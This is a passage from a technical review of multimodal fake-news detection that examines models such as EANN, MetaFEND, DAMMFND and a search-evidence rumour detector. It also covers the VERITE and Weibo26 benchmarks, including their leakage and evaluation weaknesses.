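The team tested EANN on MediaEval's tweets and on the Weibo collection later used for MVNN. After they removed tweets without text or an image, the Twitter data had 7,898 fake and 6,026 real tweets with only 514 different images.

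MediaEval lists its events, and its training and test sets have none in common. The Weibo posts have no event labels, so the team used single-pass clustering to group them into events. This method adds each post in turn to the most similar cluster, or starts a new one if none is similar enough. The team then split the data into training, validation and test sets in a ratio of 7:1:2, with no cluster in more than one set. As with the clusters for MVNN, if the algorithm splits an event into two clusters, that event could still appear in both the training and test sets.

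The first row of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that 57 percent of the Twitter test posts and 52 percent of the Weibo ones were fake.

| Model | Twitter accuracy | Twitter F1 | Weibo accuracy | Weibo F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "fake" | 57% | 0.73 | 52% | 0.68 |
| Text only | 53.2% | 0.568 | 76.3% | 0.748 |
| Image only | 59.6% | 0.593 | 61.5% | 0.645 |
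| attRNN | 66.4% | 0.676 | 77.9% | 0.789 |
| EANN without the discriminator | 64.8% | 0.617 | 79.5% | 0.800 |
| EANN | 71.5% | 0.719 | 82.7% | 0.829 |

On Twitter, the text-only model did worse than labelling every tweet fake would have. More than 70 percent of the tweets concern a single event, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the model learned features specific to a few events. The Weibo posts cover a wider range of stories, and there text was much more useful than pictures for detecting fake posts.

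The discriminator mainly helped EANN find more of the fake tweets. Recall on Twitter rose from 49.8 to 63.8 percent, while precision barely changed. Even so, EANN's F1 score is slightly below what a classifier would get by labeling every tweet fake.

The Twitter result is also less certain than the number of tweets suggests, because many tweets share the same image or video. MediaEval's 2016 test set has 2,228 tweets but only 130 images and videos, so a gain of 6.7 points is at most about 150 tweets, roughly the number that nine images or videos account for on average. The team stopped training early on Twitter, but the paper doesn't say which data they used to decide when to stop. The Twitter split has no validation set, and if they used the test set, the scores are too high.

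The Weibo evidence is better. The 3.2-point gain there amounts to about 60 of 1,900 test posts, and adding a discriminator also improved both the text-only and image-only models. But better image features may matter more than the discriminator. EANN gained 7.6 points when Qi and colleagues gave it MVNN's features, although their training and test posts may have covered some of the same events.

The paper overstates EANN's lead over attRNN, the best competing model on the Twitter data. It reports gains of 10.3 percent in accuracy and 16.5 percent in F1, but those are the relative gains over EANN without the discriminator. The relative gains over attRNN are 7.7 and 6.4 percent.

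During training, the discriminator's loss first fell, then rose and levelled off. Wang and colleagues interpret the rise as the removal of event information. The rise shows that this discriminator could no longer classify posts by event, but another might still be able to. A stricter check would be to freeze the trained extractor and train a new discriminator on its features.

### When one cue has two meanings

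Hiding the event works well for cues that occur in only one event, but it can't help when a cue occurs in both events and means something different in each. In the earlier question-mark example, a classifier that can recognise the event is right 70 percent of the time in both the storm and the manhunt. If the extractor hides the event, the classifier's average accuracy on these posts falls to 50 percent.

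Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, constructed an extreme case. Applied to posts, it works like this:

1. Posts about event A have a feature *x* spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −0.5 are fake. Posts about event B have values between 1 and 2, and those below 1.5 are fake.
2. The rule "fake if *x* is between −0.5 and 1.5" classifies every post correctly.
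3. An extractor adds 1 to the values from A and subtracts 1 from the values from B. Both events now fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, and no discriminator can separate them.
4. Values above 0.5 are now fake in A and real in B. Whatever a classifier answers for a given value, it is wrong in exactly one of the two events.

The error rates for A and B therefore add up to 100 percent. A classifier that gets every post about A right gets every post about B wrong, even though the extractor has hidden the event completely.

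Zhao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error for a new event:

error on the new event ≤ error on the old event + difference in features + difference in labelling rules

Adversarial training tries to reduce the first two terms but does nothing about the third. In the example, it makes the two events' labelling rules directly contradict each other. Hiding the event is most likely to work under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their meaning stays the same, because the third term is then zero.

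### When the event gives away the label

Gradient reversal can also weaken a useful cue when events have different shares of fakes. Suppose 80 of the 100 storm posts are fake but only 20 of the 100 bombing posts are. Capitals still appear in 60 percent of fakes and 20 percent of true posts. That makes 52 storm posts and 28 bombing posts in capitals, so a post in capitals now comes from the storm 65 percent of the time. The discriminator can use capitals to help identify the event, so gradient reversal weakens the cue even though it works equally well in both events.

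If every storm post is fake and every bombing post is true, the classifier and the discriminator have the same task. With *λ* = 1, if both have learned the task equally well, their gradients cancel and the extractor learns nothing.

EANN's training data has many such events, since 12 of MediaEval's 17 development events contain no real tweets. The event that dominates the collection is probably Hurricane Sandy, which has similar numbers of fake and real tweets. That balance may be why the discriminator still helped.

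Hiding the event can reduce accuracy when events differ in their share of fake posts. In the 2014 retest, about 75 of every 100 labelled tweets about Sandy were fake, compared with 38 of every 100 about Boston. A classifier whose features contain no trace of the event has to flag the same share of both. If it flags 60 of every 100, it misses at least 15 fakes about Sandy and wrongly flags at least 22 true tweets about Boston, which makes at least 37 errors in 200. Flagging a different number wouldn't lower that minimum, so average accuracy across the two events can't exceed 81.5 percent, even if the original posts contained a perfect sign of falsehood.

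The theorem by Zhao and colleagues also covers events that are only partly hidden:

error on A + error on B ≥ ½ × (*d*(labels) − *d*(features))²

Here *d* is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The theorem applies when the labels of the two events differ at least as much as their features. For the shares from Sandy and Boston, *d*(labels) is 0.32. If the features are identical, the two error rates must add up to at least 5 percentage points. The count gives a higher minimum of 37 points. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their limit isn't necessarily the tightest.

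The theory assumes that the program has unlabelled posts from the new event and can match their features to those of the old one. EANN trains without posts from the new event and only matches past events with one another. The limits therefore apply directly to pairs of training events, and nothing ensures that a new event will have similar features.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect with gradient reversal on three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. In all four experiments, accuracy on the new collection rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the original collection kept rising. Without labelled posts from a new event, a newsroom couldn't tell when training had passed that peak.

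*Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) describes methods of this kind as "fundamentally flawed" when label shares differ. It proposes matching features within each class instead. For EANN, that would mean comparing fakes about the storm only with fakes about the bombing, and true posts only with true posts. Capitals would then not help the discriminator identify the event, because they appear in 60 percent of the fakes about each event. EANN's training posts all have labels, so the discriminator could make this comparison for any event that has both kinds of post.

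*MetaDetector* keeps the adversarial approach but applies it selectively, with a weighting meant to limit the harm when a past event is very different from the new one.

### Adapting with five labelled posts

A detector can also learn from a few labelled posts about an event instead of hiding the event. *Multimodal Emergent Fake News Detection via Meta Neural Process Networks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach with a model called MetaFEND. The paper has the same first author as EANN and uses the same two sources of data. It reports that the share of fakes differs greatly between events, and argues that knowledge shared across events can't handle these differences alone.

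MetaFEND uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task. Its training imitates the arrival of a new event:

1. The program takes a past event and sets aside a few labelled posts, called the support set.
2. It has the network classify each support post with the others as a reference, and uses the errors to adjust the network by one small step.
3. The adjusted network classifies the event's remaining posts. For each one, it finds the most similar support post and takes that post's content and label into account.
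4. The program uses the errors from the third step to improve the network's starting point, so that one small adjustment works better for the next event.

For a new event, only the first three steps are needed. In one example from the paper, the support set had four true posts and one fake, and the fake was the most similar to the post being classified. An average weighted by similarity wrongly labelled the post true, because the four true posts together outweighed the fake one. Using only the most similar post correctly labelled it fake.

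The team used different events for training and testing, and gave every model five or ten labelled posts from each test event. VQA was originally designed to answer questions about pictures, and MAML is an older meta-learning method that adjusts the network but doesn't look up similar posts.

| Model | Twitter, 5 posts | Twitter, 10 posts | Weibo, 5 posts | Weibo, 10 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
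| EANN | 70.0% | 70.6% | 76.4% | 77.5% |
| VQA | 73.6% | 73.5% | 76.9% | 77.8% |
| MAML | 82.2% | 85.2% | 74.7% | 75.9% |
| MetaFEND | 86.5% | 88.8% | 81.3% | 82.9% |

VQA, which has no event discriminator, now scored slightly higher than EANN in all four tests. This fits the idea that removing event information is counterproductive once there are labelled posts to learn from. These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2018, because the team kept only events with more than 20 posts. EANN's accuracy with five Twitter posts also had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, more than half the gain that the 2018 paper attributes to the discriminator on Twitter.

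MetaFEND's result on Twitter is probably too optimistic. The 12,617 tweets share 514 images, about 25 tweets per image. The team split each event's tweets at random between the support set and the test set, so a test tweet may have the same picture as a labelled one, and MetaFEND can then copy that tweet's label. On Weibo, where most posts have different pictures, its lead over VQA with five labelled posts was 4 points, compared with 13 on Twitter. Wang and colleagues note that the Weibo support posts contain no such direct clues.

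Because the division is random, the labelled posts could come from any stage of the event. A fact-checker in the first hour would have to use the earliest posts, which may be less typical, and would need to check five of them before MetaFEND could start.

Choosing those posts carefully may help. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Multi-source Domain Adaptation for Multimodal Fake News Detection*, select a varied set of posts on which several classifiers give inconsistent answers. They report results 2.45 to 9.1 percent better than those of earlier adaptation methods.

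### Keeping information about the topic

Newer models often work with domains (broad topics such as health or politics) rather than single events. An early example is the model in *Embracing Domain Differences in Fake News* (Silva et al., 2021), which preserves both the knowledge that domains share and the knowledge specific to each. MMDFND, introduced in 2024, also models both kinds of knowledge.

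*DAMMFND* (Lu, Tong and Ye, 2025) splits the features of each post into two branches. One learns to identify the domain. The other learns features from which a domain classifier would give every domain the same probability, much like the features EANN tries to produce. EANN would keep only the second branch, but DAMMFND also uses the first to decide how much weight to give to the text, the picture and the combination of the two.

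This addresses the problem of a cue with two meanings. Lu and colleagues give the example of "virus", which means different things in health and technology posts. They also suggest that pictures may matter more in entertainment news and text in political news.

However, the model can use the domain as a shortcut to the label. In the Weibo21 collection, 76 percent of posts about disasters are fake, compared with 27 percent of posts about finance. A model that learns to rate disaster posts as more likely to be fake would do well on this collection but badly on a disaster with mostly genuine pictures.

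On the older Weibo collection, Lu and colleagues report accuracies of 93.4 percent for MMDFND and 94.4 percent for DAMMFND. Both are much higher than EANN's 82.7 percent, but the test is different: the same nine domains appear in training and testing, and the description of the split doesn't mention keeping events apart. *IMEX-FND* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 82.5 percent for EANN on Weibo, but only 90.7 percent for DAMMFND. That is 3.7 points below Lu and colleagues' figure for DAMMFND, a larger gap than its one-point lead over MMDFND.

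Training on more domains doesn't always help. Lu and Li (2026), in *From Blind Transfer to Wise Selection*, retrained MMDFND and DAMMFND on Weibo21 with one domain missing. They conclude that posts about society can make a model worse at judging science news, while science posts do less harm to its judgment of society news. Their model, PANDA, therefore uses information from only the two most helpful domains. The finding about science should be treated with caution because Weibo21 has only 236 science posts. If a fifth of them are in the test set, each one changes the accuracy on science by about 2 percentage points.

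In that experiment, the domain used for testing was still part of the training data. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Model for Fake News Detection*, leaving one or three domains out of training and testing on those. Their model, RAMM, gives a large language model the new post and the most similar labelled post from the training data. It did better than three other models on the missing domains, but the comparison didn't include MMDFND or DAMMFND. On FineFake, an English collection, those two models and RAMM reached only 79 to 81 percent even with every domain in the training data.

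Testing a model on an unseen domain is also different from testing it on an unseen event. An earthquake tomorrow would belong to a domain that is well covered in these models' training data, but its pictures and rumours would be new. To measure how well a model handles new disasters, researchers would have to train it on some disasters and test it on others.

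## Real photographs with false captions: the VERITE benchmark and image lookup

Most of the detectors described so far look for signs of falsehood inside the post, but an unaltered photograph with a plausible caption may contain none. The picture that circulated as the wreck of flight MH370 showed a crashed plane, so it matched its caption. Somebody had to know that the photograph was taken in New York in 2009 to find the error.

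### How common false captions are

*AMMeBa* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) analysed 135,838 English-language fact-checks published up to November 2023. A team of 83 trained raters recorded whether each false claim relied on a picture, video or sound recording, and how it misled people. In recent years, about 80 percent of the claims used such media. Throughout the period, the most common way to mislead with an image was to present it in a false context. Images that displayed a false claim as text were less common, and altered and generated images together were the least common. *COVE* (2025), which introduces a method for checking captions, reports, citing *AMMeBa*, that out-of-context images made up more than 40 percent of the visual misinformation that fact-checkers examined in 2023.

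AI-generated images were rare in the survey until the spring of 2023, but by the end of that year they were nearly as common as ordinary photo edits. Part of the rise reflects what fact-checkers chose to cover, since many organisations checked the same few generated pictures early in 2023, such as one of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket.

Newer figures come from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, sorted 66,135 image posts with such notes, dating from 2021 to January 2026:

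| Type of image | Share |
|---|---|
| Genuine, in a misleading context | 60.2% |
| Edited | 23.3% |
| AI-generated | 16.3% |

A program assigned these weak labels from keywords in the notes and the answers of an AI model. They matched manual labels for more than 90 percent of the images in a sample.

The 60 percent includes posts in which the photograph is what the post says it is. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, divided 26,979 image posts from Community Notes into finer categories. The largest, with over 7,000 posts, was "slanted" images, which give a biased or exaggerated impression. For example, one post claimed that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was banned on all Apple and Google devices, but showed a headline about its removal from app stores in Italy and some other countries. Pictures with the wrong event, person, place or date were less common in this dataset but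 were the largest group in a sample of AMMeBa's fact-checks. Professional fact-checkers may prefer claims they can clearly disprove, and a wrong date is easier to disprove than an exaggeration.

AI-generated content accounts for a growing share of fact-checks. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO, 2025) counted 1,722 fact-checks in October 2025, of which 210, or 12 percent, were about AI-generated content. For December, the count was 252 of 1,605, or 16 percent, including content altered with AI (EDMO, 2026). By October 2026, such content accounted for nearly a quarter of everything one British organisation checked, according to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026). These counts include videos and claims without pictures, so they can't be compared directly with the shares for images. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) still describes out-of-context content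 as the largest category of visual misinformation that professional fact-checkers handle.

### One picture, two captions

As with the MH370 picture, a detector that receives only a photograph must give the same answer whatever the caption. If one post gives the correct date for a photograph of a collapsed bridge and another gives a false date, the detector will be right about one post and wrong about the other. A larger network or more training data can't change this. *The Paradigm Shift* (Ai, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of detectors that use large AI models, notes that text alone is also not enough when the falsehood lies in the mismatch between words and picture.

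The limit on accuracy depends on how people use each picture. If picture *i* appears in *tᵢ* true posts and *fᵢ* false ones, the best an image-only detector can do is give the more common answer every time:

highest possible accuracy = Σ max(*tᵢ*, *fᵢ*) / Σ (*tᵢ* + *fᵢ*)

A classifier that sees only the image can reach at most 90 percent accuracy on a picture with 90 false posts and 10 true ones, and at most 50 percent on a picture with 50 of each. This limit matters a great deal for an ordinary photograph of a flood, which may appear in true posts one year and false posts the next. It hardly affects a picture of a shark in a flooded street, because posts with that picture are almost always false.

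In the MediaEval collection, every tweet with the same picture has the same label. The formula then gives 100 percent, so the test can't reveal this weakness.

### Good scores from half a post

In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model needs both the text and the picture of a post to score well on older benchmarks. They used CLIP to convert the text and pictures of MediaEval's tweets into numbers, then trained small networks on the text, the pictures or both. The training and test sets cover different events. A model that always answered "fake" would score 57 percent.

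| Input | Settings chosen on the test set | Settings chosen on held-back training data |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 74.7% | – |
| Picture | 83.7% | 81.0% |
| Both, joined together | 80.5% | 77.3% |
| Both, with an attention mechanism | 79.7% | 76.7% |

The first column gives scores when the test set is used to choose settings, as in several earlier studies. Their papers don't specify a validation set, and the published code of MVAE and another model, SpotFake, shows that the developers chose settings this way. This makes scores too high, by about 3 points here.

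In both columns, the network with only the picture did best. Papadopoulos and colleagues use the term unimodal bias for cases like this, where a model that uses only the image or only the text does as well as or better than one that uses both. They also paired one picture in turn with its own caption and two from other tweets, and the combined model classified all three pairs as "true".

The 3.7-point lead is uncertain because the test set's 1,090 tweets share only 104 images. The lead amounts to 40 tweets, about as many as four images account for on average. Still, adding text showed no benefit in this experiment, although many papers had used this collection to test models that combine text and pictures.

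The 81 percent is also much higher than the 59.6 percent that EANN's image-only version reached on MediaEval tweets. Better image features are one likely reason. Papadopoulos and colleagues also point out that the collection consists mainly of altered and digitally created pictures, and CLIP may recognise many of these by their appearance. This could also work for new events, but it would not help with a genuine photograph of a bridge whose caption names a different one.

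COSMOS, a benchmark of 1,700 captioned pictures, has the opposite bias, towards text. A text-only network scored 72.6 percent, compared with 66.9 and 61.8 percent for two networks that also received the picture. The true captions come from news organisations and the false ones from Snopes, so differences in wording may reveal the label. In a sample of 200 pairs, 41 percent were false claims with a loosely related picture, which a model can judge from the text alone.

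### How VERITE pairs pictures and captions

VERITE was designed to make each half of a post useless without the other. The team started from articles by Snopes and Reuters about miscaptioned pictures, and built up to three pairs from each. One article concerned a railway bridge that had collapsed into a river:

| Photograph | Caption | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge near Murmansk, Russia | It collapsed in June 2020 in Murmansk | True |
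| The bridge near Murmansk, Russia | It collapsed in 2022 during the Russia-Ukraine war | Miscaptioned |
| A collapsed bridge in Chile | It collapsed in June 2020 in Murmansk | Swapped photograph |

VERITE's own name for the last class is "out-of-context", although the miscaptioned photographs are out of context too in the usual sense.

The photograph from Murmansk appears once with its true caption and once with a false one, and the true caption also appears once with a wrong photograph. A model therefore has to compare the photograph with the caption.

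The team took several steps to remove other clues:

1. They left out articles in which the picture was only decoration or somebody had altered it to deceive.
2. They removed words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", which often mark a false claim in a fact-check.
3. They rewrote the true and false captions in the same style, beginning with phrases such as "An image shows".
4. They searched Google Images for the swapped photograph, using keywords from the true caption, and kept only pictures with a clear connection to it.

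VERITE contains 338 true pairs, 338 miscaptioned ones and 324 with a swapped photograph, 1,000 in all. They come from 338 articles published between 2001 and January 2023. The collection is small, and its tidy captions look less like real posts than MediaEval's tweets do. But it covers hundreds of separate stories, while MediaEval covers a few dozen events.

Always choosing "true" from the three possible answers scores 33.8 percent. A model that sees only the picture can get at most 662 of the 1,000 pairs right, because each original photograph appears in two pairs with different correct answers, and the model can get only one of them right. This maximum assumes that it also recognises all 324 pairs with swapped photographs. By the same reasoning, a text-only model can get at most 676 right.

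Image-only models scored between 33 and 38 percent, hardly better than guessing. This result depends partly on the training data, because Papadopoulos and colleagues trained their models on other collections and used VERITE only for testing. A model trained on part of VERITE might learn to recognise the swapped photographs, since they came from a Google search instead of a fact-check.

### Training on artificial mismatches

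Fact-checkers have not documented enough miscaptioned photographs to train a large network, so researchers manufacture false pairs from genuine news photographs. Papadopoulos and colleagues compared three main methods:

- **Swapping photographs.** NewsCLIPings combines a true caption with a photograph from another news story, chosen to be similar.
- **Swapping details.** A program replaces the names, places or dates in a true caption with others of the same kind.
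- **Borrowing false captions.** CHASMA, the team's own method, takes misleading captions that people wrote on the discussion site Reddit. For each news photograph it uses CLIP to find a caption that fits either the photograph or its original caption.

Borrowed captions contain irony and exaggeration, as real misinformation often does, but they can be true by accident. In a sample of 100 CHASMA pairs, 6 were correct, such as a picture of firefighters near a fire with the caption "Firemen battling a blaze".

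The table shows how networks with an attention mechanism scored on new artificial pairs of the same kind and on VERITE. For this comparison, the networks only had to separate true pairs from one type of false pair, so guessing would score about 50 percent. The last column shows the results for text-only networks.

| Training data | Artificial pairs | Task on VERITE | VERITE: picture and caption | VERITE: caption only |
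|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped photographs | 84.3% | True or swapped photograph | 72.0% | 46.5% |
| Swapped details | 91.2% | True or miscaptioned | 58.6% | 59.2% |
| Borrowed captions, without repeats | 94.3% | True or miscaptioned | 58.4% | 64.8% |

All three lost accuracy on real cases, by more than 30 points on miscaptioned photographs. These losses are similar to those between Hurricane Sandy and the Boston bombing, but here the shift is from falsehoods generated by a program to ones written by people. A network can learn the patterns left by a program that replaces "Paris" with "Oslo", but these differ from the patterns in captions that people invent.

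Text-only networks also did slightly better than the combined ones at recognising miscaptioned photographs. When the test leaves out the swapped photographs, each true caption appears only once, in a true pair, so a network can benefit from learning how true and false captions differ in wording. The team therefore advises against splitting the benchmark into two separate tests.

On the full three-answer test, the best model, trained on all three kinds of artificial pair, reached 52.1 percent accuracy. Its text-only version reached 43.7 percent and its image-only version 34.8 percent. Adding the borrowed captions raised accuracy by 4.4 points, a relative gain of 9.2 percent. The model correctly identified 71 percent of the true pairs and 52 percent of those with a swapped photograph, but only 33 percent of the miscaptioned ones.

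Miscaptioned photographs are hard to detect because a false caption can fit the picture as well as the true one. A picture of a collapsed bridge, for example, fits "2020" as well as "2022". Comparing picture and caption can expose a sunny street labelled as a hurricane, but not the wrong year for the bridge.

Newer vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, encode far more information about the world than the networks of 2023. They may recognise a landmark or read a street sign. Ai and colleagues report that models trained to match pictures with text have systematic weaknesses in handling negation and the positions of objects. Even a model without these weaknesses would need information from outside the post to date a photograph that contains no clue to when it was taken.

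### Finding where a photograph came from

Reverse image search starts from a picture instead of words. The search engine describes the picture as a list of numbers, much as the researchers did when they matched copies of the Boston photographs, and looks for web pages with pictures that have similar descriptions. A fact-checker then works through the results:

1. Find the oldest copy and note its date.
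2. Compare the place, people and event in the earlier captions with the new claim.
3. Look for details that could settle a disagreement, such as a photographer's name or a wider view of the same scene.

Finding an older copy of a photograph is much stronger evidence than finding none. If a reliable page showed the photograph in 2009, the photograph can't show a crash in 2014. If no older copy turns up, the photograph may be new, or the search engine may have missed the original. But an older copy doesn't make a post false if the caption openly describes the picture as an archive photograph.

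Dufour and colleagues found that fact-checks often mention a reverse image search, and almost all of those searches succeeded. The true success rate must be lower, since fact-checkers have little reason to write about a search that found nothing.

COVE automates this work by predicting the photograph's true context, such as its date, place and event, and then comparing the new caption with that context. On real cases, its F1 score, averaged over the classes, was up to 4.5 points higher than the best competing models' scores. Another system, Sniffer, first compares the picture with the caption, then retrieves evidence and writes an explanation. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, earlier research had not established whether the verdicts of such systems help the people who read them.

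Some systems look up other posts instead of web pages. RAMM, the retrieval model by Li, Yu and colleagues, summarises the underlying story of each post and searches its own collection for posts with a similar story. This lets it recognise another version of a familiar election rumour. But a collection made before an earthquake has no posts about it, while the web may already have the ten-year-old photograph that people are sharing as a picture of the earthquake.

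### A detector that uses search results

*Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features* (Li and Sun, 2026) describes a model that combines search results with several of the older approaches. Li and Sun tested it on MR2, a collection of Weibo and Twitter posts labelled as rumours, non-rumours or unverified. MR2's creators searched the web for each post's picture and text and saved the results, so the model doesn't search the web itself.

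It classifies a post in five steps:

1. **Describe the post.** BERT converts the text into a list of numbers, and a CNN called ResNet34 does the same for the picture.
2. **Look for traces of editing.** The model applies a Fourier transform to the whole picture, which measures how strongly brightness varies at each scale. It discards the broad gradients and passes the finer variation to another CNN. MVNN's frequency branch, by contrast, worked on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
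3. **Weigh the evidence.** The model takes up to five pieces of text and five pictures from the search results. An attention mechanism compares each with the post and gives more weight to those most relevant to it.
4. **Combine post and evidence.** For the text and the picture separately, the model calculates a number *α* between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the two descriptions: *α* × post + (1 − *α*) × evidence. It then merges text and picture in a similar way.
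5. **Classify.** The model adds the editing traces, and a small network calculates the probabilities of the three labels.

The mixing in step 4 matters because the attention weights in step 3 always add up to 1, as they do in MVNN. If all five results are equally irrelevant, each still gets 20 percent of the weight. The model can then ignore them only by raising *α* close to 1.

During training, the model also learns to compare the picture with the text. A program called BLIP writes a short description of each picture, and the model adjusts its features so that the text of a non-rumour is closer to its own picture's description than to the others in the same batch. For post *i*, the loss is

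*L* = −ln [exp(*sᵢᵢ*/*τ*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*sᵢⱼ*/*τ*)]

where *sᵢⱼ* is the similarity between text *i* and description *j*, and *τ* controls how strongly differences count. With three posts and a *τ* of 0.1, similarities of 0.8 for the right description and 0.2 and 0.1 for the others give a loss of only 0.003. If the right description scores 0.3, the loss is 0.41. Li and Sun leave rumours out of this matching, because their text and pictures may not belong together.

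### What the evidence added

The main measure is the average of the model's accuracy on the three classes. Li and Sun removed parts of the model in turn to see how much each contributed. The published precision and recall fit test sets with 178 rumours on Weibo and 129 on Twitter, which gives the counts in this table:

| Version | Weibo: average accuracy | Weibo: rumours caught, of 178 | Twitter: average accuracy | Twitter: rumours caught, of 129 |
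|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 94.9% | 171 | 94.1% | 118 |
| Without search results | 91.9% | 154 | 91.8% | 113 |
| Without editing traces | 92.2% | 153 | 91.1% | 100 |
| Without BLIP descriptions | 93.1% | 155 | 92.4% | 109 |
| Without adjustable mixing | 91.4% | 149 | 91.7% | 110 |

Search results raised average accuracy by 3.0 points on Weibo and 2.3 on Twitter. On Weibo, the model detected 17 more rumours with them, but the share of unverified posts it recognised fell from 96.3 to 92.3 percent. On Twitter, it detected only five more rumours, a difference that might easily disappear in another training run. Li and Sun don't test a version that uses the search results alone, so the figures show how much they help a model that already does well without them.

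The last row suggests that search results help only if the model can adjust how much weight it gives them. Without adjustable mixing, the model did slightly worse than the version with no search results. Accuracy was highest with a maximum of five pieces of evidence. With fewer, the model had too little context, and with more, it received too many irrelevant results.

The gain may be modest because the design leaves out much of what a fact-checker would use. As Li and Sun describe the data, the image search provides similar pictures, and the text evidence comes from a search for the post's words. No step compares dates. The model would receive the MH370 photograph's 2009 caption only if a search for the words of the 2014 post happened to find it.

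The test also doesn't show how well the model would do on a new event. Li and Sun used 80 percent of the posts for training, 10 percent for validation and 10 percent for testing, and they don't mention keeping posts about the same event out of both the training and test sets. The version without search results was already about 92 percent accurate, and some of that accuracy may come from stories that were also in the training data.

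### Why lookup should work on new events

A photograph published before an event can't show that event, whether it is a storm, a bombing or an election. An old date therefore means the same thing in every event, unlike a question mark. In statistical terms, P(*y*|*x*) should stay nearly the same across events when *x* is the existence of a copy older than the event. A program could apply this rule to a new kind of event without training examples from it.

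But a neural network that receives search results won't necessarily learn the rule. If most rumours in its training data are about celebrities, it may learn to classify posts as false when their search results come from gossip sites. Testing it on held-out events would show whether this has happened.

Lookup also depends on finding something. If a search produces useful evidence for a share *c* of posts, and accuracy is *a* with that evidence and *b* without it, then

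overall accuracy = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

With invented values of 95 percent for *a* and 55 percent for *b*, overall accuracy is 79 percent if searches succeed for 60 percent of posts, and 63 percent if they succeed for 20 percent. The success rate could vary widely between events, even if the rule stays the same. A rumour that uses old war photographs would be easy to expose. During a flood where hundreds of residents post new pictures, most searches would find nothing, and a false caption on one of them would go unnoticed.

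AI-generated images have the same problem because there is no original to find. Dufour and colleagues noticed that fact-checks of altered images included an unaltered version less often in 2023, just as generated images became common.

Even when an original exists, the search may miss it. Many images in the AMMeBa survey were screenshots, collages or pictures with added text, and some were photographs of a screen. Such changes can keep a search engine from finding the original. The page with the original may also have disappeared, as happened to many tweets with fake pictures of Hurricane Sandy.

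Slanted images cause a different kind of failure, because the search can succeed without showing that the claim is false. It would show that the headline about DeepSeek was genuine, but somebody would still have to compare "some countries" with "all devices".

### When the search finds the answer

Search results can also make a test too easy. Suppose researchers collect a false post from 2020 and search for its picture in 2023. The results may include a fact-check titled "No, this photo does not show the Beirut explosion", and a model given that title has only to repeat the verdict. The fact-check did not exist in the first hour after the post appeared, so using it is leakage if the model is meant for breaking news.

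Li and Sun don't mention removing pages published after the posts in MR2. If searches for rumours often return fact-checks and searches for unverified posts don't, a model could also identify unverified posts by the lack of a fact-check.

Finding an existing fact-check is useful when an old rumour returns, as the shark picture did after several hurricanes. Judging a new claim is a different task and needs a separate test. For that test, researchers would have to save the search results when each post appears, or discard every page dated later than the post. They would also have to hold out whole events and report accuracy separately for posts with and without an older copy of the picture, since a high score on the posts without one could not come from lookup.

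## AI-generated news images: the Weibo26 dataset

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, and AI-generated pictures and videos of the damage spread while the storm was still crossing the Caribbean. *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* (Chan and Sobhan, 2025, Associated Press) describes clips with millions of views, including one that showed four sharks in a flooded hotel pool. Old footage also circulated, according to *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* (EBU Spotlight, European Broadcasting Union).

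One still picture appeared to show Black River Hospital with its roof torn away. Full Fact traced the earliest copy it could find to an account whose profile read "Real disasters. AI visuals". Google confirmed that the picture contained SynthID, an invisible watermark that several of its AI products add, and satellite images showed that the real hospital has a different layout. The storm did damage the hospital, however, and the capture shown in the generated Maduro picture also happened.

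Most datasets for detecting false posts record only whether a post is true, not whether any of it is AI-generated. Shen and colleagues built Weibo26, a dataset of 15,154 Chinese posts from 2024 to 2026, to record both.

### Six kinds of post

The team started from true reports that reliable sources had confirmed and false ones that fact-checkers had debunked. They left some posts as they were (the paper calls these "native") and used others as raw material for generated versions. Each post in the collection is one of six types:

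| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Native | A confirmed report with its original picture | A debunked story with its original picture |
| Generated text, original picture | A model wrote new text for a true report's picture and kept the facts | A model wrote text for a true report's picture and changed a name, place, date, number, cause or outcome |
| Original text, generated picture | A model drew a picture to match a true report | A model drew a picture to match a false story |

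Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-VL, wrote the text. The pictures came from six image generators: Flux, Hunyuan, Kandinsky, Kolors, PixArt and SDXL.

Three reviewers then checked whether public evidence supported each post's label and whether generated material kept or changed the facts as intended. The team kept a post only if all three agreed, and regenerated or discarded the rest. This should make the labels more reliable than weak labels, but removing ambiguous posts also makes the test easier, as does the team's earlier exclusion of satire and disputed opinions.

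Weibo26 has 9,473 true posts and 5,681 false ones, so always answering "true" would give 62.5 percent accuracy. 5,583 posts are native, and the other 9,571 contain AI-generated text or pictures. The precision and recall of detectors tested on the dataset imply that about 35 percent of the posts have generated text and about 28 percent have a generated picture.

To limit leakage, the researchers left out any original post they had used to generate a new one, so a generated version never appears beside its source. They also grouped the posts into clusters of similar stories and split whole clusters between training, validation and test data in a 3:1:1 ratio. As with the MVNN clusters, posts about the same event can still end up in different sets if the algorithm puts them in different clusters.

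### Why "generated" does not mean "false"

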